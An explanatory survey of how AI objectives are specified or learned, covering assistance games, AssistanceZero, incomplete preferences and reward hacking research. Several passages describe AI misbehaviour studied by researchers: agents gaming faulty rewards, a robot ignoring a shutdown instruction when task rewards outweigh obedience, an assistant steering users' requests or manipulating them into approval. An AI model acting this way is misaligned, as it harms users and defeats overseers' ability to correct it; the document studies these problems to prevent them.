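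Worst-case planning has its own drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Its choices can also depend on which option the designer treats as the zero point. If one action is worth exactly 0 under every candidate reward, the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. In the example with the red square, asking Alice would work better than caution. If asking reduced the reward by 1, the robot would average 8.5, because it would cross for 15 half the time and take the detour for 4 the other half. The researchers likewise expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

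The method also depends on the candidates it starts with. If none of them comes close to what Alice wants, the robot can't work out what she wants by reasoning about her written reward. The robot also has to know what environment she had in mind, which a designer may never have recorded.

### The assistance game

Inverse reward design treats the designer's message as a single piece of evidence. An assistance game extends the idea to everything a person does while working with a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these elements:

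- A set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how their actions change the state.
- A hidden parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't.
- A reward function R that depends on the state, both actions and θ. Both players receive the same reward.
- A prior belief about the starting state and θ, which both players know.
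- A discount factor for later rewards.

In each round, the two players see the state and choose their actions, both receive the reward, and each sees what the other did. The robot then updates its belief:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × probability that a human with preferences θ would act this way

This is the calculation the taxi made when pedestrians covered their ears. The probability on the right comes from a model of how people with given preferences behave. If the model is wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions. Russell gives the example of a machine that watches somebody lose at chess. If it assumes people always choose the best move for their purposes, it may conclude that the player wanted to lose.

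In the textbook's terms, the performance standard in an assistance game is the reward function with the true θ filled in. It is fixed from the start, and the robot cannot change it. The textbook's critic fits less well because, as with the taxi and its horn, the robot has no copy of the standard to apply. The robot does part of the critic's job by using its belief about θ and its model of the human to interpret people's actions as evidence of how well it is serving them.

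In a forerunner of the assistance game, by Fern and colleagues (2014), an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this earlier model treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person is a player who can take the robot's learning into account, and so has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Somebody who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each,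 worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

Making one of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ), so the human should prefer one of each to two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, the human should prefer one of each to two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so a robot that assumes people always act as if alone would misread a person who is trying to teach it.

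Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. In an ordinary expert demonstration, the simulated human went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In an instructive demonstration, the simulated human visited several good areas, and the robot did better afterwards on every measure. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar advantage with real people. Participants completed a cooking task more successfully with a robot that expected them to teach than with one using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

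### Helping before learning is complete

An assistance game can also represent the approach of learning a reward first and optimizing it afterwards. In such a game, the human demonstrates during a learning phase, and then the robot acts without learning anything more. The office-supplies example has this form. The question is what a robot gains if it can learn and act at the same time.

Shah and colleagues (2020) found that an assistant that stays uncertain about its objective can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning can, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). A hypothetical taxi ride shows one reason. A passenger gets in while talking on the phone and has not said whether to go to the station or the hospital. The call will last ten minutes, and the routes to both places are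 the same for the first ten minutes. A taxi that must finish learning before it acts can wait, which loses ten minutes, or guess, which loses twenty minutes if it is wrong and ten on average if both destinations are equally likely. A taxi that can learn while acting sets off along the shared route and asks when the call ends, losing no time.

The taxi can follow this plan without knowing the destination yet, but it must expect to find out and stay on the shared road until it does. It also has no reason to ask about anything that will not affect the trip, whereas a separate learning phase might include questions about motorways and coast roads even if the passenger only ever travels across town. An assistant that weighs each question as the taxi weighed the one about its horn will ask only when the answer could change what it does next.

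Developers who learn the reward first can reply that they also keep learning, since they can update the reward model between rounds of training. Those updates help the next version of the agent, but the current version still treats its reward as settled while it acts. It has no reason to keep an option open in case later feedback favors it, unless the people judging its behavior happen to reward doing so.

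Shah and colleagues also showed how to reduce an assistance game to a simpler problem. If the assistant takes the human's way of acting as given, finding its best policy is the same as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem in which a single agent cannot see everything that matters. Here, the hidden information includes θ. Methods for training agents on such problems can therefore be used to train assistants.

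The conversion makes the dispute with advocates of a fixed standard smaller than it first appears, because the rule that assigns a reward for each possible θ is still fixed in advance. The designer no longer has to say which θ is correct, but has to provide the candidates, a prior belief over them and a model of how people behave under each. Listing a passenger's possible destinations is easier than saying in advance where every passenger wants to go, but it is not obvious that the same is true of everything people care about.

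### AssistanceZero

For several years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house, and an assistant can place or break blocks but cannot see the plan. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the structure and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

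The researchers first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behavior directly from the rewards it receives. Basic PPO produced an assistant that did nothing useful. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan puts most blocks in the wrong place and loses points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward made this worse, because a good or bad score might have come from the human's actions.

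One change was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead. With a shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by taking over work that the human would do just as well.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating possible sequences of moves, but it needs to know the rules for scoring them. An assistant doesn't know what a block is worth or what its human partner will do next, so AssistanceZero trains one neural network to make four kinds of output from the history of the game:

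- the actions the assistant should consider
- the total reward likely to follow
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- the human's next action

The third output is the assistant's belief about the goal. The planner combines it with the predicted human actions to simulate what would happen next. For example, if the human has outlined a rectangle on the ground, the network may predict a foundation there, so digging it out scores well in the simulations. The assistant may wait to add a window until it has more specific evidence.

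The assistant also needs a model of a human to practice with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Models that only maximized reward built far too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Models that only imitated people predicted their individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and the models fell behind. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which completed 26% of a house in three minutes and 75% in ten, compared with 25% and 80% for people.

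They then trained three assistants and tested each with this human model. One predicted what the human would do next and did it when confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The second was the same assistant after further training to imitate an expert human helper. The third was AssistanceZero. The results were as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
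|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also found AssistanceZero useful, rating its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

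These results show that an assistant can act usefully under uncertainty about a very large number of goals. They are weaker evidence that assistance games beat learning from human judgments, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a full version of learning from judgments. They explain that this method would be hard to apply in Minecraft, since a judge would have to decide, for instance, whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

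The training also relied on a critic of the textbook kind. The simulator had the plan of every practice house, which the assistant could not see, so it could score every block exactly. The assistant had to work without a score only when it worked with real people. This approach needs many practice goals that resemble what people will want, which a collection of house designs provides for Minecraft.

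For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and a second language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the assistant would be trained over a whole conversation, it could get more reward by asking a clarifying question early. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. For programming tasks, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the user cannot see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user had not noticed.

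### What theory can guarantee

AssistanceZero works in practice but comes with no proof of how close it gets to the best possible teamwork. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that a human and an assistant repeat many times. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. The players have to develop a kind of language, since an action can be useful in itself and the assistant can also learn from it what the human wants.

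The problem is hard because there are so many possible strategies. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, the human can assign an action to each preference in 10¹⁰ ways and the assistant can assign a response to each action in 10¹⁰ ways, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. The algorithms avoid searching through them all by using diminishing returns. The more action-response pairs the players already have, the less each additional pair helps them.

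Over many rounds, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks toward zero. The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Leaving out constants, that is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the players agree on a code beforehand, so that the human can announce a new strategy through a sequence of actions, the total grows only as the square root of T, and the shortfall per round reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false.

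The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. The human's strategy must change rarely, and the assistant must adapt quickly when it does. In this version of the game, the assistant also sees the reward after each round, so it again has something like the textbook's critic. The preferences must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If they can, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn.

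Some games are much easier. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which one human action is enough to reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

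Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would certainly do this, while someone who wanted B and ignored the robot would do it half the time, since either block could go first. The weights are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for A and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for B, so the probability of A rises only to one-third. The robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot's prior belief in A is below one-third, the person cannot get A, even if the robot assumes people are perfectly rational.

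A robot reasons differently if it expects the person to teach it. A person who wants B can put the first block on top, which tells the robot that the goal is B because A has no block there. Starting on top is less likely to mislead the robot than starting at the side and takes no extra effort, so a person who starts at the side probably wants A. If the robot assumes the person is fully rational, the probability it assigns to A rises to 1, and it puts its own block at the side.

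Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible teamwork if every goal has its own signal and signaling has no downside for the human. The robot can check these conditions quickly, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions. Many tasks will not meet them. With three possible shapes and still only two places to put a block, at least two shapes would have to share a signal. The robot must also be right about how people reason. Earlier critics worried that such robots would misunderstand people who were not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot still responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result. Their test is a calculation for the block example, so it cannot show whether real people would choose the signals the robot expects.

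### Instructions as evidence

Most people who use a language model tell it what they want instead of leaving it to infer this from their actions. Russell counts commands and requests, like everything else people do, as evidence of preferences, even though an instruction could naturally serve as a fixed objective. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI similarly asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

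An instruction can be strong evidence of the objective without being the objective. Suppose the taxi thinks a passenger is equally likely to be in a hurry or not. The passenger says "take the motorway," which 95% of hurried passengers and 5% of the others would say, so the probability that the passenger is in a hurry rises to 0.95. If the passenger had only glanced at a watch, which 60% of hurried passengers and 30% of the others do, it would have risen to about 0.67. If the taxi has just received news of an accident on the motorway, it has reason to suggest the coast road, because the passenger is probably in a hurry, whereas a taxi that treated the instruction as its objective would join the queue on the motorway.

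In a basic assistance game, the only limits on the robot's actions come from its belief about what the human wants. OpenAI's models must also stay within firm boundaries that the company sets and remain subject to human oversight, even if a model is confident that a user wants something harmful. An assistance game also specifies a calculation, with a probability for each possible objective and a rule for updating it, while the Model Spec describes conduct that developers have to train a model to follow. A model could learn to ask sensible questions in familiar situations without tracking any such probabilities, and its developers would then have less reason to expect it to ask in unfamiliar ones.

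## The case against a single objective to be learned

In an assistance game, the machine assigns a probability to each objective a person might have, which assumes that the person has one of them. Designers make the same assumption when they fix the standard in advance or learn it from people's judgments before optimizing it. Some researchers reject this assumption. They argue that a person's values may not produce a complete ranking of outcomes, in which case there is no correct standard to write down or learn. The problem is harder when a machine serves many people, or one person whose values change.

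### Choices that a small improvement does not settle

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between two countries. One is a democracy where the person risks severe poverty, and the other offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, because freedom and security are good in such different ways.

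Being unable to choose is different from finding the options equally good. Suppose the secure country now offers an extra $10 a month. If the options had been equally good, any improvement would have settled the choice, but the person may still be unable to choose. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

A single number for each option cannot represent a gap. If neither country has the higher number, their numbers are equal, and the extra $10 must then put the secure country ahead. Two numbers for each option can represent it, as these invented scores show:

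| Option | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 9 | 3 |
| Secure country | 4 | 8 |
| Secure country with $10 more | 4 | 8.1 |

If one option counts as better than another only when it scores at least as high on both values and higher on one, then the extra money improves the secure country. But with or without the money, that country is neither better nor worse than the democracy.

Completeness is one of the five conditions in Bowling and colleagues' theorem about reward functions, so no reward function can exactly express a goal with gaps. A defender of single objectives might reply that gaps are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone holds a visa for the secure country with the extra $10. They have no preference against swapping it for a visa to the democracy, or against then swapping that for a visa to the secure country without the $10.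 After both swaps, they have lost $10. Tan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that people can avoid such losses by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule may make the first swap but not the second. The rule requires people to remember past options, but it undermines the claim that a rational agent must have complete preferences.

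Tan and colleagues object to using a single reward in systems that help with large parts of a person's life. They don't object to it in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. A taxi's designer, for example, can probably put a price on ten minutes' delay.

### Doubting that the person has a utility function

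Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On Berlin's view, there are no right weights for these values. Spizzirri concludes that the utility function an assistance game tries to estimate may not exist. The robot in such a game is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, so it cannot represent doubt about whether the person has one.

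The choice of country shows how this could mislead a robot. Suppose it considers three possible objectives, under which the democracy is better, the secure country is better, or the two are equal. It asks the person, who replies, "I can't say." The robot will probably take this as evidence that the two are equal. It will then conclude that an extra $10 a month would make either country the better choice, and it will grow more confident each time the person repeats the reply.

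One remedy is to keep a separate score for each value and discard any option that another option beats. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem. A system that moderates online posts, for instance, has to weigh free expression against users' safety and then either remove a post or leave it up. If neither choice beats the other, the system can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, though asking every time would be impractical at scale.

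Spizzirri also argues that AI systems can change what the words in their standards mean. An assistant may learn to get explicit approval before acting, and later build such close rapport with users that they approve things they would once have refused. The original standard did not specify that approval must be free of manipulation. Spizzirri thinks retraining on recent judgments is not enough, because the system still optimizes a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri wants systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop continuously through interacting with people.

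The argument works better against a complete utility function than in favor of a system with developing values, which must also decide whether to remove the post. Spizzirri concedes this, and says that such a system would settle conflicts case by case and stay open to revising its decisions, which is "all that humans manage." Spizzirri also concedes that the system's values might drift away from people's in ways that are hard to detect, and accepts fixed standards for limited tools that people monitor.

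### An assistance game with incomplete preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the assistance game but let the person have several utility functions at once. The person may decline to choose between two options, and the robot learns from that too. In one demonstration, a program observed 100 choices and recovered two hidden utilities, apart from differences of scale that would not affect any choice. This partly answers Spizzirri, because a robot can use ordinary probabilities to describe its uncertainty about a person who has no complete ranking.

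Developers who collect comparisons usually make judges pick a winner. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person forced to choose between incomparable options weighs the two values, and that the weights vary slightly between occasions. With the scores above, the democracy beats the original secure country whenever freedom gets more than half the weight. Someone whose weight varies around one-half will choose the democracy on some days and the secure country on others, but they will always choose a country with the extra $10 over the same country without it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that assumes a single utility will mistake this rational person for someone who makes errors.

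The mistake affects whether the robot lets the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues study a version of the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a person. If the robot is certain what the person wants and thinks the person makes errors, leaving the decision to them is never its best choice. Forced comparisons can therefore lead a robot to bypass someone who has made no errors. If people can say that options are incomparable, no other action beats letting a rational person decide. This doesn't prove that the robot should let them decide, because other actions may also be unbeaten. The theory then gives no way to choose among them, as Spizzirri warned.

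The last term in the paper's title refers to non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one consideration to matter so much that no quantity of another can outweigh it. With Archimedean utilities, enough small gains can always outweigh a large loss. If a punctual trip is worth 1 and a crash is worth minus a million, a million and one punctual trips outweigh a crash. Non-Archimedean utilities violate the continuity condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem because, if avoiding a crash takes absolute priority, no gamble with any chance of a crash could be exactly as good as a violent but safe trip.

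Benavoli and colleagues use such utilities for shutdown instructions. Suppose a robot earns 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down and 10 for each task it completes. If it can complete 11 tasks by ignoring the instruction, it earns 110, so it should ignore the instruction. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the robot obey, but infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the total would no longer distinguish a good way of doing a task from a poor one.

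Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot compares outcomes by obedience first and uses task scores only to break a tie. With the obedience score written first, (1, 10) beats (0, 1,000), and (1, 20) beats (1, 10). They prove that a robot with this utility never blocks a shutdown it has been told to carry out, never shuts itself down when told to stay on, and still ranks tasks sensibly. The obedience score must depend on the current instruction, because otherwise the robot would always prefer to be on or always prefer to be off.

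Absolute priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so a taxi with an absolute rule against killing might never drive. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this and consider shutdown an easier case, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. They leave open how to build such priorities into a real system.

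### Norms for a role

Tan and colleagues would not make preferences the target even if they were complete. A preference shows which option a person favors but not why, and people form their preferences from reasons and values that can change. When people's preferences change because they become better informed, a machine can aim at what they would want if they knew more. This doesn't help when a well-informed person's values change. Suppose someone who loves city life would come to love the countryside after moving there. A machine that serves their present preferences should advise against the move, while one that serves their later preferences should recommend it. More data about the person would not show which preferences should count.

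Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which means not presuming to know exactly what people want, letting their values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them understand it without pretending to know the best answer. It might tell the person choosing between countries about visas and living costs without steering them toward either one.

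According to Tan and colleagues, people who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally like to receive. A reward model trained on their judgments therefore estimates a norm, although developers often say it estimates preferences.

The textbook's critic fits this proposal fairly well, since it can score behavior against the norms of a role. These norms are a narrower standard than a ranking of every possible outcome, and more people have a say in them. But norms can conflict, and Spizzirri objects that instructing a system to be helpful and harmless doesn't resolve the conflict between the two. Spizzirri would also count negotiated norms as another fixed standard if the system could not help revise them.

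Incomplete preferences may also be useful in the assistant itself. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 10 for solving a crossword clue and 4 for completing a tax return. If it maximizes its total reward, it has a reason to talk users out of asking about tax. Tan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks outcomes only within the same sequence of requests. It would prefer a good tax return to a bad one but have no preference between tax and crosswords, so it would have no reason to influence what users ask for. They say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

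### Several people, and the cost of richer models

The usual argument for combining many people's preferences into one objective rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the machine's, satisfy the conditions of utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The machine's utility must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

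U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. If two passengers share a taxi, and taking the motorway rather than the other road is worth 6 to the first and −4 to the second, equal weights favor the motorway by 2. Doubling the second passenger's weight favors the other road by 2. Nobody can tell which weights are fair by watching the passengers. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but Tan and colleagues doubt that people's utilities are comparable enough for his argument to work. The theorem also assumes that, for any two options, each person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

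Tan and colleagues prefer negotiated norms partly because these can protect a minority. If most users would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up preferences may lead to allowing it, while a negotiated rule could give copyright holders a veto. One objection is that people may fail to agree. They reply that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes, that disagreement matters little when a system affects only its own user, and that systems could follow rules people would accept if they did negotiate. The last suggestion brings back part of the original problem, because somebody has to estimate what people would have agreed to.

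Assistance games can model all these complications, since the hidden parameter θ can describe several people, change over time and contain several utilities for each person. But the calculations grow quickly. If each person has ten possible sets of preferences, a robot serving ten people has 10¹⁰ combinations to consider. Tan and colleagues cite results showing that finding the best plan under uncertainty is often impractical for large problems, and in some cases impossible for any algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees for assistants also assume that people's preferences don't depend on earlier rounds.

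Approximation helps in small cases. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept even a rough estimate of their uncertainty sometimes left the decision to the person, while a robot with only a single best guess never did. But each game had only one person with one utility, and the researchers leave games with several people to future work.

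A richer model can also fit past choices without helping to predict later ones. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence fits the purchases perfectly but predicts nothing about the next one. Designers must therefore restrict the model. They must also choose how much weight to give each person's preferences and whether to count present or later preferences. An assistance game can represent these choices, but its designers still have to make many of them.

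### When the standard is accuracy alone

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict rather than pursue anyone's objectives. One part, the world model, would generate theories that account for the available data. The other, the inference machine, would give the probability that a proposed answer to a question is correct.

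The system would favor theories that fit the data and are short, halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose one theory of how a drug works takes 20 bits and another takes 23. The shorter theory starts out 8 times as probable. If the data are 4 times as likely under the longer theory, the shorter one remains twice as probable, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If the shorter theory gives a 1% chance that a dose will cause harm and the longer one gives 40%, the system reports

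2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.14

A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a forecaster trained only for accuracy has no such preference about the weather. Forecasters are commonly scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecast of 70% gets the best average score, whether or not anyone wants rain. If the designer counted rainy days double, the best forecast would rise to about 82%. The forecaster would then be biased toward rain, which Bengio and colleagues count as a preference.

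The system still needs a critic, but the critic's standard is close to the one Russell and Norvig call universal, that predictions should agree with experiment. Because nobody has observed the right answer to many questions, the inference machine would train largely on examples generated by the world model, and its score would measure how closely its probabilities matched those the theories imply. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and data, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it. The methods had so far worked only on small, specialized theories, and a search could miss a good theory.

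The standard of accuracy still leaves some choices to the designer. The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open. Accuracy also doesn't determine which questions are worth the computing time.

People reintroduce other objectives when they use a Scientist AI's answers. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal and carrying out its replies. Bengio and colleagues want to use it as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the probability of harm is too high. If people's definition of harm is ambiguous, the guardrail could consider many interpretations and block actions that are dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one. A taxi company could use it to estimate the chance that a maneuver will injure a cyclist, but the company or a regulator would still have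 to decide how much risk is acceptable.

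## Can a good enough standard be given in advance?

Whoever sets an agent's standard, whether as a reward function, a set of norms or a limit on acceptable risk, hopes that an agent that meets it will also serve people well. The standard doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to work in situations the designer never considered. When it fails, the usual result is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way that defeats the standard's purpose. In one boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for collecting power-ups went round in circles collecting them instead of following the course.

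### When a substitute reward is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward that the agent receives a proxy and compare it with the true reward, which captures what people want. The two are hackable if they disagree about the order of any two behaviors, A and B:

proxy(A) > proxy(B) and true(A) < true(B)

If no such pair exists, training that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward, whatever route it takes.

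Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks the attic alone, which is worth 1 to the owner, above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth 2.

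Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Even the attic-and-bedroom proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may take its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all behaviors the same value. Considering only behaviors that score close to the maximum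 doesn't help. If the agent has a finite list of possible behaviors, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but constructing it as the proof does requires the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

The definition is strict, perhaps too strict, as its inventors acknowledge. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because the robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though it is very unlikely to discover that behavior while learning to wash dishes. The definition also treats a trivial loss and a disaster alike.

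*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a threshold instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference agent's behavior, and optimizing it counts as hacking only if the result earns less true reward than the reference agent. A reference robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room earns an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least two rooms, so that proxy passes. The attic-only proxy may fail, because a robot that maximizes it may clean only one room.

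### What a standard leaves out

Designers omit things from a reward for ordinary reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with commercial contracts, which have gaps because writing a complete one would be impossible or too expensive. The parties to a contract can leave some gaps for a court to fill later. An agent with a fixed reward has nothing equivalent to a court, and it gives zero weight to anything the reward omits.

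Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions are harmful. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they reward the system for those two.

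The table follows the site from an invented starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete standard helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and can rise with little loss of diversity or well-being. After the third row, those losses outweigh each further gain, and the site ends up worse than it began. The proxy rises in every row, so nobody could find the turning point by watching the proxy.

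Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value will eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, under these conditions:

- The proxy omits at least one attribute that people care about.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one far enough means lowering another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is typically the case if the benefit of spending more on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute increases.
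- At least one omitted attribute can become bad enough before it reaches its minimum. (In the table, diversity and well-being stop at 0, which limits the loss.)
- The agent keeps optimizing toward the highest proxy score it can reach.

The last two conditions limit how far the result applies. A robot vacuum cleaner with an hour of battery life stops long before it uses up much that its owner values. The theorem is more worrying for a system that runs for years and reaches millions of people.

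### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often capable agents exploit faulty rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured the true reward separately. The true reward fell as the networks got larger in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden change in behavior.

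In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, because this could raise the average speed. Suppose one car merges into a stream of nine and all ten then travel at 50 miles an hour. The average is 50. If the car stays stopped on the slip road, the other nine travel at 60 and the average is 54, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

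The kind of fault in the reward seems to have mattered, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. Four of the rewards measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and the true reward fell in only one of those cases. It fell in three of the four cases where the reward left out a consideration or measured something different, such as speed instead of journey time. It also fell in the one case where the reward covered only part of the road. In the Atari game, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible did no harm, because better pilots both survived longer and earned more points.

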